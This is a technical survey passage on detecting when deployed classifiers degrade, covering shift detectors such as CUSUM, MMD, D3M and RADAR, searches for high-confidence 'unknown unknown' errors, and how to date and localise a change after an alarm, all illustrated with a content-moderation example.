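In the experiments, each time step provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples. When noise was gradually added to photographs, the classifier's average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for labels alone. A method without labels raised no alarm in the period studied. On a question-answering task, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for labels alone. Stronger second models led to earlier alarms, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with 509 with a small open model. These settings allowed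 a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen all the delays.

The deployed model can also serve as the second model, but a classifier never disagrees with its own labels, so every apparent error would be zero. Zhang and colleagues instead used a squared loss that depends on the classifier's confidence, which moved the alarm from step 790 to step 760.

Concept shift does not bias this method, because the reviewers' labels correct for the second model's errors, but it does make the reduction in variance smaller. A second model that labelled every post correctly under the platform's old policy would reduce the variance by 99% before the policy change but only by about 41% afterwards, because it would treat the newly banned posts as harmless.

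### Estimating errors without labels

If the right answers stay the same, so does e(x), and old labels can be enough to estimate the new error rate. The operator takes a labelled reference sample, gives more weight to the kinds of post that have become more common, and recomputes the error rate. In the running example, each coded post would count five times as much, and the estimate would be 8.7%. But a labelled sample of 1,000 posts contains only about 20 coded ones, so the estimate would typically be off by about 1.2 percentage points. The method also fails for kinds of post that never occurred in the reference sample.

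Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, add that the operator needs to know why the inputs changed. For example, if the recorded age of many customers drops to zero, the data pipeline is probably faulty. The customers are as likely as before to cancel their contracts, but the model now receives the wrong ages. Leest and colleagues reproduce population changes and pipeline faults separately on labelled baseline data to estimate the model's current accuracy and how much a repair would improve it. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

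Garg and colleagues propose a simpler method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). They choose a confidence cut-off so that, on labelled reference data, the share of queries below it equals the error rate. ATC estimates the new error rate as the share of new queries below that cut-off. On corrupted images, newly collected test sets and new subgroups, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

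How well ATC works depends on how the classifier scores its mistakes. If 60% of coded posts and 3% of routine posts fall below the cut-off, ATC correctly estimates that the error rate has risen to 8.7%. If the classifier is as confident about coded posts as about other posts, the estimate stays at 4.1%. The policy change does not change any scores, so the estimate stays at 4.1% while the true rate is 8.8%.

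Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a sequential test of this kind, published by Amoukou and colleagues in 2024 and meant to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. If the second model is trained on old errors, it can recognise new posts that resemble them, but after the policy change it would still predict errors according to the old rules.

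### An alarm based on disagreement

If several models fit the old data equally well but give different answers to new queries, some of them must be wrong. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, use a set of such "check models" to estimate a classifier's error rate. They train the check models to represent old and new data in the same way. If a check model is accurate on the new data, its disagreement with the deployed classifier is close to the classifier's error rate. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that any such method needs assumptions, and theirs is that some check models are accurate on the new data.

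Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn disagreement into an alarm that needs neither new labels nor access to the training data after deployment. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. **Train.** Build the classifier so that its last layer produces a probability distribution over class scores for each input. The deployed prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
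2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of held-out old inputs, sample 5,000 alternative sets of labels from these distributions, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed predictions. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
3. **Deploy.** Compute the same maximum for each batch of new queries. Raise an alarm if it is among the highest 10% of the calibration values, or another chosen share.

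D3M is meant to search for a plausible model that disagrees as much as possible with the deployed one. But the program samples the labels separately for each query, so a set of labels need not correspond to any single model. A temperature setting controls how random the labels are. At a temperature of 1, which Nguyen and colleagues used on three of four datasets, the chance that a sampled label differs from the deployed prediction is one minus the classifier's confidence. The maximum disagreement therefore depends mostly on average confidence, so D3M works much like an alarm for falling confidence, and high-confidence errors hardly affect it.

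The table shows how often D3M detected three harmful shifts, by batch size.

| New data | 10 queries | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With 50 CIFAR-10.1 photographs, a learned-kernel MMD test detected the shift 5% of the time. Detectron, an older disagreement method, detected it 83% of the time, but it requires the training data and has to retrain models during deployment.

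Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which D3M raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of batches of old data. At a rate of 10%, a platform that checks 10,000 queries a day in batches of 200 would get five false alarms a day. The researchers also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts in the table, which an operator cannot do for a shift that has not happened yet. These shifts replaced every query, whereas the spread of coded slang adds only about 16 coded posts to a batch of 200.

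Nguyen and colleagues used hospital data to test whether D3M ignores harmless shifts. Their model predicted whether patients would die within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. They trained it on data from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods up to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised fewer alarms than the methods they compared it with.

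They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Performance clearly dropped as the share of older patients grew, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best alternatives. This was a fairly easy test, since the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, and all the other methods detected the shift too.

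The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct label for a given input doesn't change. Under this assumption, if the true rule is also one of the plausible models, a deployed classifier that makes more errors on new queries disagrees more with that model. A harmful shift therefore produces disagreement.

An alarm is informative only if harmless shifts rarely cause one, and the published proof of this does not work. It requires the disagreement between two models to grow by at least twice an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs. Disagreement can never grow that much, because this distance is the largest possible change in the probability of any event, including disagreement between the models. The guarantee of few false alarms therefore covers shifts that leave disagreement unchanged or lower it, but not every harmless shift. D3M can raise an alarm when new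 queries are ambiguous, even if the classifier happens to answer them correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that an idealised D3M can miss a harmful shift no matter how many queries it receives. This happens when plausible models already disagree with the deployed one at least as much on the old data as on the new. A more accurate classifier makes this less likely, because models that fit the old data closely can't disagree as much there.

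The two-worlds argument also applies to D3M under concept shift. The policy change leaves the queries the same, so D3M raises an alarm exactly as often as it would have raised a false alarm without the change.

### Is the current decision still good enough?

Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) argue in *Deciding When to Decide* that even a proven rise in errors may not be a reason to act. Errors can rise because the task has become harder, even though no better option is available. A better option can also appear without any change in the error rate.

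Suppose a lower cut-off would make the earlier classifier flag 90% of abusive posts instead of 80%, and 5% of harmless ones instead of 2%. When 5% of posts are abusive, the error rate is 2.9% with the current cut-off and 5.3% with the lower one. When 20% are abusive, the rates are 5.6% and 6.0%. The current cut-off's error rate has almost doubled, but the lower one would produce fewer errors only if more than 23% of posts were abusive.

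Zheng and colleagues therefore test the optimality gap:

gap = (expected cost of the current decision) − (lowest expected cost of any available decision)

The RADAR method raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that the gap exceeds a tolerance. It assumes that the operator knows which quantities enter the cost but not the weights the original decision-maker gave them. RADAR first infers these weights by finding values that would make the original decision optimal on the old data. It then uses half of the new data to find the best alternative decision, and the other half to compare that alternative's cost with the current decision's. If it used the same data for both, the alternative would look better than it is.

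In one simulation, the variance of the data changed after 1,000 observations and the mean changed after 2,000. The loss depended on the mean, so only the change in the mean made the original decision a poor one. An ordinary change-point detector that used the latest 200 observations raised alarms after both changes, and the alarms faded once each change had passed out of its window. RADAR raised no alarm for the change in variance, but it kept raising alarms after the change in the mean because the decision remained inadequate.

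Zheng and colleagues also simulated a shop that divides its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, using product photographs to represent demand. The strongest harmless shift changed the pictures within the clothing group but not the demand for each group. Under this shift, a test for any change in the images raised an alarm in all 50 trials, while RADAR raised one in 6%, close to the 5% it was designed for. They then changed demand so that a different allocation became best but the cost of the current one barely changed. RADAR detected this in 68% of trials, while a test based on the current decision's cost, in the style of Podkopaev and Ramdas, detected it in only 4%.

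Their real example was the police zone map that Atlanta used from December 2011 to March 2019. An ordinary change-point detector was above its threshold at every check. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, almost three years before the city replaced the map. The new map reduced the workload imbalance between zones by 43%. A much better map had therefore been possible, but this does not confirm that the old one became inadequate in 2016.

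RADAR would still need labels if it were applied to a classifier. In Atlanta, it judged decisions by recorded response times and workloads, but judging a moderation decision requires knowing whether the post really broke the rules. With labels under the new policy, whether RADAR raises an alarm would depend on the alternatives the operator considers. If the operator can only move the cut-off, and no cut-off separates the newly banned posts from permitted ones, RADAR will not raise an alarm. If the operator can also retrain the classifier, RADAR may raise one. RADAR also infers the decision-maker's priorities once and then keeps them fixed, so it would miss a change in those priorities, such as a platform deciding that missed abuse now matters more than wrongly removed posts.

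## How does detecting a shift differ from finding unknown unknowns?

All the methods so far look for a change, but a classifier can make the same mistake from its first day in use, leaving no change to detect. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes in these photographs, so the classifier may rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

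In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost use "unknown unknowns" for errors that a model makes with high confidence. An error made with low confidence is a known unknown, because the low score gives a warning. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a system that sends a photo to a person only if the model has low confidence that it shows a cat, so nobody checks the photos that the model confidently mislabels as cats.

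Attenberg and colleagues worked on a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain any. If the classifier is right about 95% of the pages in each class, a reviewer has to check about 20,000 random pages to find one page of hate speech that was classified as harmless, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that were flagged by mistake. Labelling the least confident predictions finds more errors per label, but it skips the confident ones, which are the predictions that could be unknown unknowns.

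### Two questions about the same traffic

*A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) lists change-point detection as a related problem, citing Page's 1954 paper and the kernel test by Gretton and colleagues. Both tasks concern a classifier in use, but they have different goals.

| | Change-point detection | Search for unknown unknowns |
|---|---|---|
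| Question | Has the query distribution changed? | Which inputs does the classifier get wrong with high confidence? |
| Answer | An alarm about the traffic as a whole | Particular inputs, or groups of similar inputs |
| Labels | Not needed | Usually needed to confirm each error |
| Meaning of silence | No change large enough to detect | No confident errors among the inputs checked |

Finding no problems is weak evidence that a classifier is accurate, both in change-point detection and in a targeted search for unknown unknowns. A change-point detector may raise no alarm whatever the error rate is, as long as the traffic stays the same. If reviewers label 100 random confident predictions and find no errors, they can rule out an error rate above 3% among such predictions, at 95% confidence. A targeted search that finds no errors doesn't support that conclusion, because the predictions it labels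 are not a random sample.

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier runs in a photo app, and the operator collected the reference sample just after launch. The photos may later change, the classifier may make confident errors, or both or neither may happen.

| | No confident errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Photos stay the same | Users send black dogs and pale cats, as in the training data | White dogs have made up 5% of photos since launch |
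| Photos change | Pale cats rise from half of the photos to three-quarters | White dogs rise from 5% to 20% of photos |

A shift detector with enough data raises an alarm in both cases in the bottom row, even though the classifier handles the additional cats well. A search can find errors in both cases in the right-hand column, including the white dogs that were there from the start.

### Why a constant share is invisible

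The earlier estimates for coded slang relied on the rule that MMD² grows with the square of the change in a group's share. A short derivation shows why. Let S be the distribution of one kind of query, such as posts in coded slang, and R the distribution of all other queries. If the share of S rises from a to b and nothing else changes, the old traffic P and the new traffic Q are

P = (1 − a)R + aS

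Q = (1 − b)R + bS

The mean embedding μ of a mixture is the same mixture of the mean embeddings of its parts. Subtracting one from the other gives

μ_Q − μ_P = (b − a)(μ_S − μ_R)

The MMD is the length of this difference, so

MMD²(P, Q) = (b − a)² MMD²(S, R)

When coded slang rises from 2% to 10% of posts, the factor (b − a)² is 0.08², or 0.0064, so the squared distance between posts before and after the change is less than 1% of the squared distance between coded and other posts. With the full MMD estimate, detecting this change therefore takes roughly 156 times as many posts as detecting a complete switch from other posts to coded ones.

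If the share stays at 2%, the factor is exactly zero. As with the policy change, the old and new traffic have the same distribution, so more data, a better kernel or a different test cannot help.

The moderation platform was in this position before the slang spread. Each day the classifier got 120 of 200 coded posts wrong. A CUSUM on labelled errors would not have reacted either, because those errors were already in its 4.1% baseline. Even a test against the platform's fixed limit of 6% would have missed the problem.

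Comparing the traffic with the training data instead of a later reference sample could in principle reveal the problem. If the training data contained no coded posts, the change in share is 2 percentage points and the factor is 0.0004. With the values used earlier for the platform, MMD² is four times the random error after about 7,800 posts, less than a day of traffic. But training data usually differ from live traffic in many harmless ways, and each difference adds to the distance, so an alarm would be weak evidence of slang. Companies that use somebody else's classifier often don't have its training data. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their search for that situation, as did Bansal and Weld.

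### Paying people to beat the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to find web pages that the hate-speech classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier had misclassified, as judged by trusted reviewers.

In the first version of the scheme, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began to show them the classifier's answer at once. Most of the pages that workers then submitted were harmless ones that the classifier had flagged, which are much easier to find than hate speech that it has missed. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers responded by setting a separate task for each direction of error and by scaling the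 bonus with the classifier's confidence. An error made with almost 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and an error made with 75% confidence earned less.

For comparison, students checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. They found errors on 9% of pages for the hate-speech classifier and 16% for a second classifier that detects adult content. Among the workers' submissions, the rates were 27% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had passed an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors students found were near misses. The comparison overstates the workers' advantage, however, because they saw the classifier's answer before submitting a page and could drop any page it got right, and the rates leave out those dropped pages.

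The errors also followed patterns. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model to separate offensive from harmless pages among the workers' finds, and it did well on finds it had not seen in training. But it did badly on the errors from the students' sample, and a model trained on those errors did badly on the workers' finds, so the two methods had evidently found different weaknesses.

Later projects varied the idea. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that rewarded participants for finding misclassified pictures in Open Images, a large public collection. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method in which a program learns simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions. A worker then sees one rule and tries to contradict it. Most people shown a rule such as "white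 animals are cats" would soon think of a white dog.

People can find errors that aren't in any existing dataset, which an automatic search of past traffic can't do. But they may also submit abuse that no real user would post, and we can't tell from the results how often such errors occur in traffic.

### Choosing which predictions to label

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search. Their method takes unlabelled inputs, the classifier's answers and its confidence in them, and decides which answers a person should check. It concentrates on a critical class, meaning the class for which a wrong assignment is costly. On the moderation platform this would be "harmless". The method has five steps:

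1. Keep the inputs that the classifier assigned to the critical class with a confidence above 0.65.
2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description, such as the presence of certain words.
3. Label one random input from each group.
4. Compute a priority for each group from the results so far, and label a random input from the group with the highest priority.
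5. Repeat the fourth step until the labelling budget runs out.

Steps 3 to 5 form a bandit algorithm. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, doesn't know which of them pays best, and has to learn this by playing. Here each group is a machine and each confident error is a win. Leaving aside a correction described below, the priority of group i is

(average reward from group i) + √(2 log N / Nᵢ)

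where N is the number of labels bought so far and Nᵢ is the number spent on that group. The reward is 1 for a confident error and 0 for a correct answer, minus a small charge for the labelling cost. The square root is large for groups with few labels, which stops the program from abandoning a group after one unlucky draw.

Suppose the program has found three errors in ten labelled inputs from one group and none in two from another. Ignoring the labelling cost, the groups' priorities are 1.00 and 1.58, so the program tries the second group again. If it still has found no errors there after ten labels, the priorities are 1.07 and 0.77, and it returns to the first group. The correction accounts for each labelled input leaving its group. As a group empties, its earlier results become weaker evidence about the remaining inputs, so the correction gives those results less weight.

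On the moderation platform, 1.2% of all posts are coded posts that the classifier gets wrong, so random labelling finds one about every 83 labels. If one group contained only coded posts, three in five labels from it would reveal an error. But with 50 groups, the program first labels one post from each. The routine groups would typically produce one or two errors among those 50 labels, so the coded group would not yet stand out even if the classifier also got its post wrong.

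The method assumes that confident errors occur in clusters, as they do when a whole kind of input was missing from the training data. It also assumes that the features available to the search can distinguish these clusters, even though the classifier didn't use those features. If the search program has only the colour of each animal, white dogs and white cats end up in the same group. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without informative features, no search does better than picking inputs blindly.

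They tested the method on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, product reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. For the product reviews, they trained the classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. For the other three datasets, they removed some kinds of example from the training data.

The grouping concentrated the errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the errors were spread across the groups, and found it was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. The groups of photographs included white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. The program sampled the dogs often and the white cats less, because the training data had included similar cats.

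The complete method also collected more reward on the photographs than simpler searches, including two that picked the inputs least like the training data. Those two did worse even though they had access to that data and the bandit did not, which suggests that how unusual an input is does not reliably predict whether it will be misclassified.

The labelling budget in these tests was large, at 20% of all confident predictions in the critical class. If the moderation classifier passed 9,000 posts a day with confidence above 0.65, the platform's reviewers would need 18 days to label a fifth of one day's posts.

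### Rewarding coverage instead of numbers

Bansal and Weld object to the fixed reward for each error. The reward is the same for a near copy of a known error as for the discovery of a new weakness, and for an error on a very rare kind of input as for one on a common kind. It also doesn't depend on whether the errors found show how far a weakness extends. This reward, combined with the bandit's tendency to return to groups where it has already found errors, produces repetitive results. In one test with a classifier trained on no images of black cats, most of the first five errors the bandit found were tabby cats with the same markings, photographed near a cage.

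Bansal and Weld instead measure how much of the traffic the discovered errors help to explain. Their utility for a set of labelled inputs is

U = Σ c(x) · max s(x, q)

The sum is over all confident predictions x, the maximum is over the errors q found so far, and c(x) is the classifier's confidence. The similarity s(x, q) is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

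For example, suppose two clusters have 300 and 100 posts, all with a confidence of 0.9. Similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. Finding an error in the larger cluster adds 270 to the utility. A second error from the same cluster adds nothing, and the first from the smaller cluster adds 90. Under the fixed reward, each of the three errors would add 1.

Finding the best possible set of inputs is computationally intractable, even for somebody who already knows all the errors. But each new error adds less the more errors are already in the set, and for utilities of this kind, picking the best next input every time comes within a constant factor of the optimum. The practical version of this greedy search doesn't know where the errors are. It starts from the classifier's own confidence as an estimate of how likely each input is to be an error. After each label, it updates the estimate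 for the whole cluster:

new estimate = (λ × initial estimate + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + labels spent on the cluster)

On four datasets modelled on those of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the greedy search achieved 24% to 46% more utility than the bandit. On average, it achieved 61% of the utility that a greedy search with full knowledge of the errors would. As Bansal and Weld point out, the bandit optimizes a different objective, so its lower score on their measure was expected. The choice of reward changes which errors a search finds, but this comparison does not establish which set would be more useful to an operator.

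### Which errors should count as unknown?

A confidence threshold of 0.65 is low. If a classifier's scores are accurate, 35% of its predictions at that confidence are wrong, so users should expect those errors. Maurer and Bennette (2018) argue in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* that a search should look for overconfidence, which they define as the gap between the classifier's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct.

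Maurer and Bennette also found a problem with the coverage measure. On all four of Bansal and Weld's datasets, labelling the least confident predictions above the threshold achieved higher coverage than the greedy search, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. Maurer and Bennette repeated the comparison on 1,000 random samples from each dataset, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They blame the formula, which rewards errors that lie near confident predictions, even if the classifier was unsure about the errors themselves. Low-confidence errors are plentiful, so a search can score well by collecting many of them.

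Maurer and Bennette's alternative gives each error a reward of log(1/(1 − c)), where c is the confidence. The reward is 1.05 for an error at 0.65 confidence and 4.6 for one at 0.99. To spread the search out, they add a penalty for the average distance between each input and the nearest discovered error. They also estimate the chance of an error with a logistic regression on the labels so far, instead of using error rates for whole clusters. They report that this search was consistently better than the earlier ones at finding overconfident errors.

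Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, express the same idea as a ratio, the standardized discovery ratio:

SDR = (errors found) / Σ (1 − confidence)

The ratio divides the number of errors found by the number expected if the confidence scores are accurate. If reviewers label 100 coded posts that the classifier judged with a confidence of 0.9, they should expect ten errors. They will find about 60, a ratio of 6. A ratio near 1 means that the search has found only errors that the scores predicted.

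Their own search for image classifiers' errors uses tiny changes to the pixels. For each image, a program starts from a heavily altered version that the classifier labels differently. It then moves back towards the original in small random steps, keeping the label different, and records how much alteration remains. Images that need much less alteration than others with the same confidence go to the reviewer, because the classifier may have based its answers on fragile details instead of the object itself.

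Bennette and colleagues first corrected each classifier's scores using temperature scaling, which rescales them all by a single number fitted on separate labelled data. The search still found errors at a higher rate than the corrected scores implied. A high ratio of actual to expected errors in a targeted search doesn't prove that a classifier is overconfident in general, because the labelled inputs aren't a random sample, but it does suggest that the classifier is weak on those inputs.

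### Rules that a correct answer must satisfy

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) describes a way to look for confident errors without buying labels. A developer writes a short program that checks whether each of the model's outputs makes sense. For example, if the model detects a car in one video frame, not in the next, and again in the one after that, it has probably missed the car in the middle frame. In a self-driving car, the camera and the laser scanner should detect the same vehicles. A diagnosis of irregular heartbeat should not switch to another rhythm and back within 30 seconds, because medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for that diagnosis.

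Kang and colleagues wrote each rule in 60 lines of code or fewer. When they checked 50 random violations of each rule, between 88% and 100% involved a real error by the model. In street videos, the rules caught errors that a monitor looking for low confidence would have missed, because the model had made them with higher confidence than 94% of all its detections.

These figures measure how often an alarm is right, not what share of all errors the rules catch. A consistency rule catches only inconsistent errors. If a model labels the same white dog as a cat in every frame, a rule against flickering labels will not detect the mistake. A moderation platform could require the same decision for near copies of a post, since if two decisions differ, at least one must be wrong. But this rule would miss coded slang that the classifier passes every time.

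### Finding weak subgroups automatically

If the operator already has labelled data, a program can look for error slices, which are groups of inputs with unusually many errors. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the standard definition, under which a group is an error slice if its average loss exceeds the average loss over all the data by more than a chosen amount. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares images that share an attribute, such as the angle of an X-ray, with images of the same class that lack it.

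Most methods involve clustering the data and then trying to explain each cluster. *AIA$^{2}$* (2026) joins each text's embedding to the classifier's output probabilities and clusters the combined vectors. It uses both because embeddings alone would group texts by subject regardless of how the classifier handles them, and outputs alone would mix unrelated texts with similar scores. Lakkaraju and colleagues similarly grouped data by features and confidence.

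Other methods start from explanations. LADDER, which *CASPER* (2026) reviews, compares the average embedding of a class's correctly classified images with that of its misclassified ones and retrieves sentences that describe the difference. *GH-ESD* starts with hypotheses about what causes errors. It scores how strongly each part of an image matches a hypothesis and checks whether errors rise steadily with the score.

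*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a model that first predicts concepts people can understand and then derives the class from them. With the cats and dogs, these might be fur colour and nose shape. The method can then distinguish two causes of failure. The model may predict a concept wrongly, such as grey fur instead of white, or it may predict every concept correctly and still fail because the combination, such as white fur with a dog's nose, was rare in training. The method requires a suitable list of concepts and additional training.

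The number of clusters strongly affects what these methods find. On the moderation platform, a labelled sample of 1,000 posts contains about 20 coded ones, of which the classifier gets 12 wrong. If the coded posts form their own cluster, its error rate is 60%, which is easy to notice, but if they share a cluster with 180 routine posts, the rate is only 8.7%. Splitting all 1,000 posts into 50 clusters of 20, however, can produce false alarms. Even if every post had the same 4.1% chance of an error, two or three clusters would have an error rate of 15% or more by luck. An operator should therefore confirm a suspicious cluster with new labels.

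These methods can find weaknesses that have existed since launch, which no shift detector can do. However, they can only find weaknesses on kinds of input that occur in the labelled data, and a weak group may consist mainly of errors that the classifier made with low confidence.

### How a shift affects confident errors

A shift can make an existing unknown unknown common. When coded slang rises from 2% to 10% of traffic, the number of coded posts that the classifier gets wrong rises from 120 to 600 a day. The errors also become easier to find, since about one in 17 randomly labelled posts reveals one, compared with one in 83 before the shift.

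A search before the shift would have helped the detector too. Once reviewers know about the slang, the operator can count posts that contain it. With a perfect marker for coded posts, the CUSUM described earlier needs about 164 posts to detect the rise, while an MMD test on general embeddings needs about 1,500. Counting posts with even an imperfect list of slang terms might detect the rise sooner than a general test, but it wouldn't help detect the next kind of evasion.

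A shift can also create confident errors by bringing in inputs unlike any in the training data, as when a classifier trained on reviews of electronics is given reviews of books. How often this happens depends on whether the classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Accuracy* for 16 image encoders, each combined with a linear classifier, on four sets of satellite and aerial images. They added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

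Mean accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% with clouds of medium severity and 15% with the heaviest clouds. Confidence fell much less, so almost every classifier became overconfident, and more so as the images got worse. On average, for 9.9% of test images, the classifier was wrong with confidence above 0.9 and the corruption had moved the image's embedding further than the median distance. The total share of confident errors may well be higher, because only half of the images can exceed the median.

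Encoders trained on satellite or aerial images did worse than those trained on everyday photographs. In the first group, 14% of images met the three conditions, compared with 6% in the second. The two groups of encoders also differ in size and design, so the training images may not be the cause. Sahoo and colleagues saw a similar collapse in their toxic-comment classifiers, which failed abruptly once the disturbance of the embeddings reached 1% to 2%.

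Standard remedies did little for the satellite classifiers. Temperature scaling, which uses clean images to correct the confidence scores, still left an average gap of 0.40 between confidence and accuracy under medium clouds for the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images. Lehmann and colleagues also let each classifier abstain on the 10% of images where its confidence was lowest. This improved accuracy on the remaining images, but the gain shrank to zero as the corruption became more severe, because so many of the errors were made with high confidence.

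Lehmann and colleagues consider embeddings a more promising basis for abstention than confidence. Embeddings change when image quality drops, but some encoders' embeddings change more than others'. On a scale where 1 means the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another, the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images averaged 0.82 after corruption and the others 0.61. The encoders that made confident errors most often therefore tended to be those whose embeddings changed least. An operator who monitors only the deployed classifier's embeddings may get the weakest signal when confident errors are most common, which is another reason to use a separate encoder.

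## What should an operator do after an alarm?

Suppose the share of the moderation platform's posts that contain coded slang jumps from 2% to 10% at noon on a Tuesday. A kernel test on the latest 1,500 posts raises an alarm that afternoon. The test uses embeddings and no labels, so the operator has good evidence that the posts have changed but does not know when or how they changed, or whether the classifier now makes more errors.

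### When did the change begin?

If a CUSUM raised the alarm, the operator can estimate when the change began. *Change Detection Algorithms* uses maximum likelihood to show that the estimate is the first observation after the total last stood at zero. In the earlier worked example, the alarm came at the fifteenth observation, and the total was last at zero at the fourth. The estimate is therefore the fifth observation, which is correct.

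The CUSUM estimate of when the change began, which is the last time the running total was zero before the alarm, is usually slightly off. Wu (2004), in *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure*, calculated an average error of about three observations for a mean shift of one standard deviation, and about 12 for half that shift. These figures apply when the actual shift equals the one the CUSUM was designed for. If the shift is larger, the estimate tends to be too early. In Wu's simulations of a CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, an actual shift of 1.25 made the estimate about six observations too early on average. This happens because the total is often above zero by chance when the change comes, and a large shift then pushes it up to the threshold before it returns to zero.

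A range of possible times for the change is safer than a single estimate. In *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, Saha and Ramdas (2025) test every candidate time up to the alarm and keep those that fit the data. When the distributions before and after the change are both known, the test uses two likelihood ratios. One measures how much better an earlier change would fit the data, and the other measures the same for a later change. If false alarms are rare, an operator who drops every candidate with either ratio at 20 or more will drop the true time in at most 10% of cases. In the worked example, this leaves the first ten observations as candidates.

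Saha and Ramdas simulated the same shift with the same threshold. Their 90% confidence sets contained 9 to 12 candidate times on average, almost as many as the detection delay of 13 observations. Their method works with any detector, but its guarantee applies only to genuine alarms. In a test with a smaller shift at observation 500, the sets contained the true time of the shift in 90% of the runs with a genuine alarm but only 55% of all runs.

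*Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) reports that a larger sample makes a change easier to detect but hardly improves the estimate of when it happened, so an operator who wants to date the change gains little by waiting for more data. The paper also warns that the estimated size of a detected change tends to be too large, because a test is more likely to detect a change when chance has exaggerated it. The operator should therefore measure the size again on posts that arrive after the alarm.

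Because the platform's kernel test has no total that returns to zero, the operator can estimate the time of the change only roughly, by comparing windows of different lengths and taking the start of the one with the strongest evidence. Once the operator knows that slang is the cause, running a CUSUM on stored posts gives a much better estimate. With a perfect marker for coded posts, the typical error would be about 25 posts, or four minutes. A CUSUM on the reviewers' 100 labels a day would be off by about 80 labels, or most of a day.

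The operator can then look for events near that time, such as a software release, a new group of customers or a fault in a data feed. If the platform releases software ten times a day, an estimate accurate to the minute may leave only one release to check, instead of the ten left by an estimate accurate to the day. If the slang had spread gradually over 80 days, there would be no single moment of change to find.

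### Which posts have changed?

The operator could start by reading the new posts where the witness function is most negative. However, Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, point out that this function ignores random variation, so its extremes are not necessarily the best places to tell two samples apart. They search for better ones, which they call test locations. For a single location v and n posts in each sample, the search maximises

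λ = n × (difference in average similarity to v)² / (variance of that difference for one pair of posts)

A program finds v on half of the data and uses the other half to test whether the samples really differ there.

Suppose similarity is 1 within a topic and 0 between topics, and each half contains 750 old and 750 new posts. A location among the coded posts has a difference of 0.08 and a λ of about 44, far above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level. If sports posts made up 30% of the old traffic, they now make up 27.6%, because the slang posts take up part of the new traffic. A location among the sports posts has a λ of only about 1.

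Jitkrittum and colleagues tried the method on research papers, using 2,000 words as features. When they compared papers on Bayesian inference with papers on neuroscience, the words that most often stood out in the learned locations included "spike", "cortex" and "markov", but also "iii". For photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the learned location emphasised the nose, the upper lip and the smile lines. The test was about as powerful as the full MMD test. With embeddings, a test location is only a list of numbers, so the operator would have to read the posts closest to it to interpret it.

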